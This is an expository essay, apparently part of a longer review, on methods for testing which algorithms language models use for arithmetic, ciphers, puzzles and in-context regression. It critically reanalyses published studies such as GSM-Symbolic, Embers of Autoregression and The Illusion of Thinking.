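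To test this, they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. It typically used the code to find the letters' positions, without being told to, and performed about as well as the human participants. Without code, it did significantly worse than the participants. With code, 46% of its wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

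This is good evidence against pure recall of familiar analogies, since code that finds positions in a list doesn't reveal which rule to apply. It's weaker evidence that counting was the problem. Without code, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, GPT-4 could also reason step by step, and the researchers regenerated its reply whenever it declined to answer. The improvement might have come from the extra reasoning. A third condition, with step-by-step reasoning but no code, would help separate the two explanations.

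The counting explanation also seems too strong for the easier problems. When the last letter moves on by one, a model can find that letter in the alphabet it has just read and copy the next one, without counting. Copying the next letter doesn't work when the last letter moves on by two. GPT-4 without code did worse on those problems, but people did too.

A direct test would be to ask the model for the letter one or two places after a given letter, with no analogy involved. If it can do that reliably and still fails the analogies, the drop is evidence against its ability to find or apply the rule. If it can't, a candidate that finds the right rule but miscounts is still viable. In any counterfactual task, a drop rules out the general procedure only after the researcher has tested the other skills the changed version requires.

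### Swapped numbers and renamed digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested both equations for addition on numbers of up to 20 digits. In the swap test, they counted how many of 50,000 pairs of numbers a model got right as *A* + *B* but wrong as *B* + *A* in at least five of ten attempts. When the models always chose the most likely token, the count was 7,442 for Qwen2.5-7B and 13,324 for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the models have "inherent deficiencies" in their understanding of addition.

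Those counts are close to what unrelated mistakes would produce. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of ordinary sums right. If its answers to the two orders were independent, it would get the first right and the second wrong on about 7,100 pairs (0.83 × 0.17 × 50,000). For Llama 3.1 8B, which got 43% right, the figure is about 12,300. This calculation is rough because accuracy also depends on the length of the numbers, but it means the large counts are little evidence that either model uses a procedure that depends on order.

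A stricter count by Yan and colleagues is much more convincing. With random sampling turned on, they counted the pairs that a model got right in all ten attempts in one order and wrong in all ten in the other. If order made no difference and the attempts were independent, this would happen on at most about two pairs in a million. It happened on 1,771 of the 50,000 pairs (3.5%) for Llama 3.3 70B and 151 (0.3%) for Qwen2.5-7B. So neither model can have used only the column totals on these pairs, though they are a small minority.

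The renaming test replaced the ten digits with letters. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 93% to 10% for GPT-4o, and from 99% to 16% for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, fell from 88% to 25% on a separate score for handling carries.

However, the prompts differed in more than the symbols. For ordinary sums, the prompt only asked the model to think step by step. For letters, it listed 55 single-letter sums and gave a column-by-column procedure, but did not specify which digit each letter stood for. Instructions like these can lower scores by themselves. When Yan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B written rules and worked examples for ordinary digits, its score for handling carries fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%. With letters, that score was 0.1%, so the prompt may explain part of the drop but not most of it.

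De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, tested an easier version and got very different results. They told the models which symbol stood for which digit, used numbers of three to five digits, and accepted answers in ordinary digits. With meaningless strings of letters as symbols, GPT-4o got 94% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 100%, although the test had only five different sums, each repeated ten times. Renaming alone evidently did not cause these models' failures in the other study. But this version lets a model translate the sum into digits and add it as usual, so success is weak evidence about how it adds.

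In the same study, De Leeuw and colleagues tested whether performance changed when the symbols formed a sentence. It shouldn't if a model translates each symbol using the key. They chose words so that 34825 + 6071 read "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both scored 90% when the symbols were random words but only 40% when they formed short questions like this, so using words was not the main problem. This rules out a translation procedure that ignores meaning, at least as a full description of what these two models did. OpenAI's o1 still scored 94% on the short questions, which makes the paper's conclusion that language models have no genuine reasoning ability look far too broad.

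The familiar meanings of digits seem to interfere too. When Yan and colleagues replaced digits with other digits, Qwen2.5-7B got 1% of sums with one to three digits right, compared with 55% when they replaced digits with letters.

### Plus and quus

Passing a perturbation test on some inputs doesn't guarantee passing it on others. A puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke makes the problem vivid. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Your past answers fit addition, but they fit a function that Kripke called quus just as well:

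*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Quus passes the swap test on every pair because its definition treats the two numbers alike, but it can fail a test that raises one number by 1. In addition, this raises the result by 1, but 56 quus 3 is 59 and 57 quus 3 is 5. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, any function that always follows this rule and returns *b* when given 0 and *b* must be addition. However, nobody can check every number, and tests that use only numbers below 57 can't distinguish quus from addition.

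Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, conclude from the puzzle that accuracy on a finite test can't establish that a model has learned a rule. They propose testing separately whether a model can state a rule and whether it can apply it. They paired each of 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with a new problem that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. The model wrote a formula for the original problem, such as (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, then used that formula to solve the new one.

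Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 92% and 90% of the new problems directly. Using their own formulas, they solved 87% and 72%. The two models differed in how well they could use a rule they had written themselves, which their direct scores did not show.

With much larger numbers, Qwen3-32B's score using formulas fell to 44%. It had written the correct formula for 191 of the original problems. It solved 181 of the matching new problems with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the largest ones. The formulas hadn't changed, so the extra errors came from applying them, and harder arithmetic is an obvious explanation. These errors are poor evidence that the model failed to recognise the problems' structure.

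The same researchers gave models an exact rule for adding from right to left and asked them to write down every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those. In the other 66 cases, the model either found the answer another way or recorded its steps badly, so the correct sum is not evidence that it followed the rule.

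### New numbers in familiar word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tests whether models have learned to solve the problems in GSM8K or depend on having seen them before. It turns 100 of these problems into templates and produces 50 versions of the set with different names and numbers. A general procedure should ignore the names and change its answer to fit the new numbers. The paper reports that nearly all the models it tested scored significantly differently on the new versions.

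The paper's statistical test treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact. But a model with a true accuracy of 90% will often score 87% or 93% on 100 questions. If it was lucky on the originals, its average on the new versions will look like a drop. Critics therefore argued for a test that allows for chance in both scores. The paper acknowledges the objection but replies that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main point. That reply isn't convincing if the drop is small, because chance is then one of the main rival explanations.

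*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and, considering each separately, found a significant effect in eight. With a 5% threshold, chance would normally produce about one false alarm in 20. But for five of the eight, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. A drop that depends on the format is weak evidence that the model was recalling the original problems.

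*GSM-SEM* (2026) makes larger changes to the meaning of the problems. On its altered GSM8K questions, accuracy fell by 2.8% for GPT-4.1 and by a statistically insignificant 1.1% for Grok 3. With the strictest filter on the altered questions, accuracy fell by 12% and 14%, respectively. These larger drops may be due to the problems being less familiar, but a strict filter could also select harder ones. Both models date from 2025, as do the newest models in Barman and colleagues' study, so the drops may be much smaller in current models.

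### Choosing the controls

Suppose we want to know whether a network adds by a procedure that works equally well in any base. We could compare its accuracy in base 9 and base 10, but the sums should be as similar as possible in every other way. One way to set up the test is this:

1. Use only separating inputs. For example, 32 + 45 is 77 in both bases, so it can't separate a decimal table from a general procedure.
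2. Use the same prompt for both bases, including the words "base 10" in the ordinary version. Then repeat the test with several other wordings and answer formats. A drop that appears with only one of them is probably a problem with the prompt.
3. Include bases that differ in familiarity, such as 8 and 16 as well as 9 and 11. If accuracy follows how common the base is, and not how many digits or carries the sums involve, that points towards recall.
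4. Match the length of the numbers and answers, in both digits and tokens, and the number of carries. Base-9 sums reach three digits sooner than decimal ones, so a random sample would make base 9 look harder than it needs to be.
5. Match how probable the correct answers are as text. De Leeuw and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did better on more probable tasks and inputs, even when probability should have been irrelevant, and common answers could give a similar advantage. The simplest solution is to use sums with the same answer: 36 + 48 in base 9 and 37 + 48 in base 10 are both 85, with one carry each.
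6. Test the skills that the changed task needs, such as naming the next number and adding single digits in base 9. Then supply those skills, for example by putting a table of single-digit sums in both prompts, and see whether the gap closes.

If the gap remains after all this, we can rule out a procedure that works equally well in any base, at least for that network and those prompts. If the table of single-digit sums closes the gap, the better candidate is longhand addition with memorised decimal digit sums.

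## Measuring how performance falls as problems get harder

Another way to test a candidate algorithm is to keep the task the same and make the problems larger. A network that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly may fail on most twenty-digit ones, and the way its accuracy falls as the numbers get longer is evidence about how it adds.

A lookup table's accuracy depends on how often each problem appeared in the training data, so it falls with problem length only because longer problems are usually rarer. If a step-by-step procedure has a constant chance of error at each step, its accuracy falls geometrically with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of error per step, it solves about 90% of ten-step problems and 45% of eighty-step problems.

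When a network answers in a single pass, its number of layers limits how many steps it can run in sequence. If its algorithm needs one step per item, performance should therefore stay flat up to that limit and then drop to chance. If the network uses different procedures for different problem sizes, performance can change irregularly and may even rise in places.

These shapes appear only if the researcher chooses the right measure of difficulty. Suppose a network follows a carry through at most three columns. Its accuracy drops sharply after three when plotted against the longest chain of carries in each sum, but declines smoothly when plotted against the number of digits, because longer numbers are more likely to contain a long chain. The researcher therefore has to base the measure of difficulty on the candidate algorithm and make a separate plot for each candidate.

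### Shift ciphers

Larger problems tend to need more steps and to be rarer in training data, so accuracy often falls in a similar way whether a network uses lookup or a step-by-step procedure. Shift ciphers, which move every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet, make it possible to tell the two apart. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding moves each letter back three.

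McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used these ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* to test whether language models do better when the task is common or the answer is probable text, even when only one answer is correct. They expected this because the models learn by predicting the next word of internet text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable text and 13% when it was improbable.

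How common the shift was also affected GPT-4's accuracy. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, which makes it over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

Three candidate algorithms differ in which of the 25 possible shifts should be easy and which hard. A lookup table of familiar letter pairs should do best at 13. A procedure that counts back one letter at a time should get steadily worse from 1 to 25. A procedure that counts in whichever direction is shorter needs min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps for a shift of *n*, so it should do as well at 25 as at 1 and do worst at 13.

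Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested all 25 shifts on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. They used seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens, so that tokenization would not vary. They sorted the strings into five groups by the probability GPT-2 assigned them, from words like "mariner" at the top to nonsense like "xcbrouw" at the bottom. They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each group at every shift.

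When asked for the answer directly, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When told to decode one letter at a time and write each letter down, it averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect when the task used numbers from 0 to 25 instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic. An exact procedure would have been nearly perfect on letters too, which means GPT-4 was not using one there.

When the model worked letter by letter, its accuracy generally fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered between 20 and 25. The recovery rules out counting only backwards, which would take the most steps at those large shifts. The jump at 13 also rules out counting the shorter way around the alphabet without help from memory, since 13 would then need the most steps. The decline on either side of 13 is hard to explain by lookup alone.

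GPT-4's wrong letters also support two-way counting. At shifts of 20 to 23, many of them were the letters it would get by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. For a shift of 20, for example, the shorter route is six places forward, and GPT-4 sometimes gave the letter six places back.

A regression on GPT-4's answers found that the number of steps, the popularity of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a highly significant effect. That doesn't show where each factor acts. A closer look at two shifts helps, because it compares the letters in GPT-4's working with its final answer:

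| Shift | Strings | Working correct | Final answer correct | Wrong working, right answer | Right working, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | most probable | 26% | 53% | 34% | 7% |
| 4 | least probable | 21% | 8% | 1% | 14% |
| 13 | most probable | 16% | 70% | 55% | 1% |
| 13 | least probable | 16% | 26% | 19% | 9% |

GPT-4's working was about equally accurate for words and nonsense strings. Probability mattered mostly at the end, when GPT-4 put the letters together. If its working gave S, T, A, Z, it might write STAY, which could fix a mistake if the correct answer was a word but would create one if the answer was nonsense. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 gave the wrong final answer for two thirds of the nonsense strings it had worked out correctly.

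Correcting towards likely words can't explain the results for nonsense at a shift of 13, where GPT-4 reached the right answer after 19 of its 84 wrong workings. At a shift of 4, it did so after only one of 79. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has a second route at 13, straight from the coded text to the answer through memory. This is good evidence for that route. (Across all shifts, they report that final answers were generally less accurate than the working, so these two shifts may not be typical.)

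The same numbers can be used for a rough test of whether the noise per step is constant. Decoding seven letters at a shift of 4 takes 28 steps, and an error rate of about 5% per step would explain why 21% to 26% of the workings were correct. At a shift of 13, the same rate over 91 steps would leave only about 1% correct, but 16% were. Either memory also helped with the individual letters, or the noise per step was not constant. Comparing the workings at shifts of 12 and 13 would help show which.

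Training a model to reason reduced these effects without removing them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were very probable, but worse at 12 than at 13 when they weren't. High accuracy on the easy items had hidden the effect of the shift's familiarity.

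A newer design has no correct answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives small models random strings of letters as if they were coded messages. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so if a model's answers consistently favor one shift, that bias must come from the model or the prompt.

### A formula with a plateau

The geometric curve starts to fall with the very first step. *A model of errors in transformers*, by Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli, predicts a curve that stays close to 100% for a while and then drops. It applies to repetitive tasks with one correct answer, such as addition, and rests on four assumptions:

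1. On a given task, the network behaves like a small transformer whose settings are slightly off, and the same small transformer describes it at every problem size.
2. The network writes a wrong token when its internal error exceeds a threshold.
3. The largest error in the course of an answer has *q* independent components, each with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.
4. The standard deviation of these components grows in proportion to *c*, the size of the problem, because the network pays a little attention to irrelevant tokens and a longer problem has more of them.

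The accuracy *a* is then

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where *r* measures the noise, γ(*s*, *y*) is the integral of *t*ˢ⁻¹*e*⁻ᵗ from 0 to *y*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral taken to infinity. In other words, *a* is the probability that the squares of *q* standard normal variables add up to less than *q*/(*rc*²). The drop is centred near *c* = 1/√*r*, where accuracy is between 55% and 73% for the values of *q* in the paper's successful fits.

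To see what happens on very large problems, note that *y* = *q*/(2*rc*²) becomes tiny. Over such a short range *e*⁻ᵗ is almost 1, so γ(*s*, *y*) is close to *y*ˢ/*s*. Substituting *s* = *q*/2 gives

*a* ≈ (*q*/(2*rc*²))^(*q*/2) / Γ(*q*/2 + 1),

which is proportional to *c*^(−*q*). The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2*q*, twice as large, but its own appendix agrees with this derivation. The difference is substantial: with *q* at 3, doubling a very large problem divides the accuracy by 8, not by 64.

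The exponent is nearly impossible to check, though, because it only applies where accuracy is already very low. The plateau is much easier to test. This table compares the formula, with *q* at 3, to two simpler kinds of noise. All three curves have the same accuracy at 60 steps:

| Steps | Constant noise per step | Noise per step proportional to size | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78% | 88% | 99% |
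| 60 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 120 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 240 | 14% | 0.04% | 2% |

### How well it fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could reason before answering. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each size. The table gives 1/√*r*, the size at which accuracy has dropped to roughly 60%, and *q*, both in the order Flash, DeepSeek, Pro:

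| Task | Unit of size | 1/√*r* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | items | 61, 66, 141 | 4.2, 4.2, 1.8 |
| Multiply and add repeatedly | steps | 102, 45, 132 | 13.9, 2.8, 1.0 |
| Find the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers | items | 88, 51, 82 | 11.1, 4.2, 13.6 |
| Tower of Hanoi | moves | 62, 34, 115 | 3.2, 3.4, 3.0 |
| Plain addition | digits | 16, 16, no fit | 1.5, 2.3, no fit |
| Addition by prescribed steps | digits | 24, 32, 21 | 3.5, 3.1, 0.6 |
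| Binary addition | digits | 11, 15, 14 | 9.5, 5.2, 8.1 |
| Multiply by 7869 | digits | 7, 8, 11 | 2.5, 5.5, 4.8 |

The fits were good nearly everywhere, but the paper reports that the geometric curve did not fit well. This is evidence against constant, independent noise at each step in these models. Bie and colleagues found roughly independent carry errors when models added numbers, but they had asked those models to write only the answer.

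The exception was Gemini Pro on plain addition. It followed the curve only when a prompt prescribed the steps. The prompt also avoided the word "addition", to discourage Pro from using a method it had already learned. If Pro switches between algorithms for numbers of different lengths when it isn't given these steps, no single small transformer describes it, and the first assumption is false.

The meaning of *q* is more doubtful. Raju and Netrapalli interpret it as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If so, *q* should be higher for decimal addition, where each digit has nine wrong alternatives, than for binary addition, where each has one. But the fitted values are higher for binary. Pro's value of 0.6 on prescribed addition is also hard to read as a number of competing tokens. It's safer to treat *q* as a number that adjusts the shape of the curve.

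This weakens the case for the fourth assumption too. If errors from different tokens were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation would grow with √*c* instead of *c*. The two versions fit equally well on average, and the researchers preferred *c* because it gave more plausible values of *q*.

A better way to test the explanation is to reduce the supposed cause. If models make mistakes because they attend to the wrong digits, labelling the digits should help. With one prompt, Flash wrote each number as a polynomial, so that the power of *x* marked each digit's place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Pro did with the ordinary prompt, and its 1/√*r* rose from about 7 digits to 16. This supports the attention explanation, although the prompt also changed the multiplication procedure.

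A smooth curve can appear even when errors aren't random, because each problem might have its own fixed obstacle, with larger problems more likely to contain one. Repeating the same problems would help tell these apart, since random errors vary between attempts and a fixed obstacle causes the same failure every time. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, reports that one step a model consistently gets wrong makes success practically impossible, even with a majority vote over many attempts.

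Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that this happened in roughly 20%, 48% and 33% of the failures examined on three tests of AI agents, though it warns that judging individual steps was subjective. A curve showing only the share of fully correct answers can't reveal this effect, because the first uncorrected mistake already makes the answer wrong. Detecting it requires measuring accuracy on the steps that follow a mistake.

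### Is it a failure to compose?

Some researchers attribute these declines to errors that accumulate over many steps. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri and colleagues, studied tasks that combine many simple operations, such as long multiplication. It proves that if a model has a fixed chance of error each time it multiplies by a single digit, its chance of getting the whole product wrong approaches 100% as the multiplier gets longer, even if it adds up the results perfectly.

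Raju and Netrapalli read the paper as suggesting that transformers lack the power to compute composed functions. The proof doesn't depend on this limitation, because it assumes a small error in each step. It also can't be used to identify the kind of noise, since all three curves in the comparison above also approach zero.

The repeated multiply-and-add task tests composition more directly, because each result becomes the input to the next operation. The noise formula fit all three models' results on this task, and according to that fit, Pro still solved more than half of the 130-step problems. This is strong evidence that models can compose operations, at least when they can write out their working, but we can infer little from it about what a model can compose in a single pass.

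### The dispute over "collapse"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested the models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which the researchers called a "collapse" of reasoning.

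Plotting accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi against the number of disks makes any decline look sudden, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks take at least 31 moves and eight take at least 255. A model with a constant 1% chance of error per move would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Accuracy can therefore appear to collapse at eight disks even if the model is no more likely to make an error on each move.

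Raju and Netrapalli avoided this problem by always using ten disks and asking for only the first *c* moves. They also supplied a rule for finding each move, so the models didn't have to work out a strategy. Accuracy still fell as *c* increased.

Shojaee and colleagues had also given the models an algorithm, and were surprised that it didn't help. But if a model already knows the method and makes mistakes carrying it out, supplying the method shouldn't help much. They replied that the algorithm also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. That makes prior knowledge a weaker explanation, although errors in carrying out the moves could still be the main limit in both puzzles.

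They also set DeepSeek R1 to always choose its most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of the puzzles with random sampling. This rules out random token choice as the cause of the collapse, but not the attention errors that Raju and Netrapalli propose, because those occur before the model chooses a token.

Two other findings are harder to explain by noise alone and suggest that the models changed their approach on large puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the ten-disk solution. If the model followed that procedure with a constant error rate per move, its first error should come at about the same place in both puzzles. The models also wrote less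 reasoning as the puzzles approached the sizes where they failed, even though a step-by-step procedure should need more.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the models were cutting long answers short. At about ten tokens per move, an answer for more than 12 or 13 disks would exceed a limit of 64,000 tokens. The reported failures started well below that, so Lawsen suggested that models stop before they reach the limit, and quoted one model's output that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Early stopping may explain some failures, but not the typical one, because a model that only stopped early would make no wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

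Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could follow it for 32,767 moves.

His other objection was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study counted those cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

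Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. This is further evidence that output length doesn't fully explain the failures.

On River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy because one pair can stay with the boat and take the others across one pair at a time. Everyone stays with their agent, and the same two moves repeat until the end. With the smaller boat, the solver has to search for one of very few safe sequences. The number of pairs and the number of moves are therefore both poor measures of difficulty for an algorithm that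 searches.

### Reasoning length as a measure of effort

When accuracy is close to 100%, the length of a model's reasoning can still show which problems take more work. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the rarer second-letter task. A procedure that just picks out the letter in a given position should need about the same effort for both. However, in three of the five pairs of tasks they compared, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens.

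A candidate algorithm can also predict how fast the model's reasoning should lengthen as problems get bigger. Longhand addition, written out once with a fixed amount of text per column, grows in proportion to the number of digits. Dalton found that the reasoning version of Olmo-3 7B's token count grew faster than that, which rules out a single pass with a fixed amount of text per column. The model might still be using longhand, with repeated checks or restarts.

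Psychologists use response times in much the same way, and several studies have compared them with reasoning length. The best known is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025). MIT News reports that arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most. The correlation between DeepSeek R1's reasoning length and human response times was 0.97 across seven kinds of task and averaged 0.57 within a task.

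The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only seven averages and almost any sensible procedure would find grid puzzles harder than sums. The correlations within tasks are more useful, but they may partly reflect question length, since longer questions can take both people and models more time. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. After the researchers controlled for length, the relationship between human and model effort remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found a positive relationship for o4-mini but no general match between models and people.

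Even a strong correlation is consistent with many algorithms, since two different procedures can both take longer on hard problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, makes this point about its own comparison.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, varied the reasoning effort setting of two GPT-OSS models. The match with human times stayed almost the same at all three settings. But the settings barely changed the length of the reasoning, and made almost no difference for arithmetic, so we can learn little from this result.

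The comparisons within arithmetic are more informative. The models generally wrote more for sums with more digits or more numbers, but that could reflect the extra text to copy. Sums with and without a carry can be the same length, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more for those with a carry at every setting. People were also slower on those sums. A lookup table would handle both kinds of sum the same way, so this result counts against pure recall. It doesn't favour longhand over other procedures that do extra work for a carry.

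## Comparing full output distributions with candidate programs

Accuracy and reasoning length each summarise a network's behaviour on a problem with one number. A language model's probabilities for every possible next token contain much more information.

Suppose one candidate algorithm gives "yes" a probability of 60% and another gives it 90%. If the network always picks its most probable token, both candidates predict "yes", so marking the answer right or wrong can't tell them apart. But if we can see that the network gives "yes" a probability of 61%, that one question is enough to show that the first candidate is closer.

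The usual measure of how far a distribution *Q* is from a distribution *P* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Here it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. If a network follows the 60% candidate and we see only its randomly sampled answers, each answer multiplies the odds in that candidate's favour by about *e*^0.31, or 1.36, on average. Odds of 100 to 1 would take about 15 samples. So the method still works when a model's developer hides the probabilities, but it needs many more runs.

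For networks that output numbers, we can measure the distance between outputs with the squared difference. In either case, we run the network and every candidate on the same inputs and average the distance between the network's outputs and each candidate's. We have to compare the network's output with the candidate's, not with the correct answer. If the correct answer is 10, a network that outputs 12 and a candidate that outputs 8 are equally accurate, but they disagree.

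### Linear regression from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a network that is shown the pairs (2, 6) and (5, 15), then the number 4, and answers 12 has somehow inferred the rule of multiplying by three. Statisticians already have many procedures for predicting from examples, and these can serve as candidates for the algorithm the network uses.

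In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each problem has hidden coefficients **w**, and the output for an input **x** is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, usually with eight terms. The prompt lists inputs with their outputs, and the network predicts the output for a new input. Every problem has new coefficients, so the network can't memorise them.

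Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If several sets of coefficients fit equally well, it picks the set whose squares have the smallest sum. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times that sum to the squared error, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Nearest-neighbour methods average the outputs of the most similar examples without estimating coefficients.

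A problem with two coefficients shows how well one number can separate these candidates. Suppose the only example so far has the input (1, 2) and the output 5, and the new input is (1, 0):

| Candidate | Estimated coefficients | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | 0.83 |
| One step of gradient descent, step size 0.05 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
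| Nearest neighbour | none | 5 |

One example can't determine two coefficients, so none of these predictions is wrong. With two suitable examples and no noise, there is only one exact solution, and every procedure that finds it makes the same prediction. The most useful prompts for telling the procedures apart therefore have fewer examples than coefficients.

Akyürek and colleagues measured the distance between two predictors *A*₁ and *A*₂ in two ways. The squared prediction difference is

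SPD(*A*₁, *A*₂) = E[(*A*₁(*D*)(**x**′) − *A*₂(*D*)(**x**′))²],

where *D* is the set of examples, **x**′ is a new input and E is the average over many random choices of both. For the implicit linear weight difference, they kept the examples fixed, collected a predictor's answers to many new inputs, and found the coefficients that best reproduced those answers. They then compared these coefficients between predictors. This recovers the rule the network is applying to a given set of examples, using only its outputs.

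On noiseless problems, the outputs of a 16-layer transformer closely matched those of least squares. The squared difference between them, adjusted for the number of coefficients, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other candidates matched the transformer considerably less well, especially nearest neighbours.

### How the best match moved

If the noise in the outputs has variance σ² and the coefficients are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² gives the smallest expected error. The researchers varied both variances, and this λ gave the best match to the transformer for every combination they tried. This is much better evidence than a good fit with a freely chosen λ, because the value was derived from theory before anyone looked at the network.

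The best match also changed with the network's depth. On noiseless problems, one-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. The paper notes that gradient descent did not fit the one-layer networks well, so it was only the closest of the candidates compared.

Least squares describes the answer more than the steps for computing it. A program can get that answer by inverting a matrix, or by running gradient descent from zero until the coefficients stop changing. The only gradient descent candidates in these experiments took one step on all the examples together, or made one pass through them one at a time. A close match to least squares therefore didn't rule out gradient descent with many steps.

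### Gradient descent or something faster

Many researchers believed that transformers ran gradient descent internally. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) says experiments suggest that they learn to do so after training on random regression problems. In the simplest version of this idea, each layer performs one step of gradient descent.

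Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue for a faster method. Their main alternative is Newton's method for inverting a matrix. If **X** is the matrix of example inputs, **y** the list of outputs and **S** = **X**ᵀ**X**, it improves an estimate **M** of the inverse of **S** by repeating

**M**ₖ₊₁ = 2**M**ₖ − **M**ₖ**S****M**ₖ,

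and the coefficients at each step are **M**ₖ**X**ᵀ**y**.

The difference in speed is easy to see with one coefficient, where **S** is just a number *s* and **M** should approach 1/*s*. Let *e*ₖ = 1 − *sM*ₖ be the relative error. Then

*e*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − 2*sM*ₖ + *s*²*M*ₖ² = *e*ₖ².

Each step of Newton's method squares the error, whereas each step of gradient descent multiplies it by a constant. Starting from an error of 0.5, five Newton steps reduce it to 0.5³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gradient descent that halves the error at every step needs 31 steps to reach the same error.

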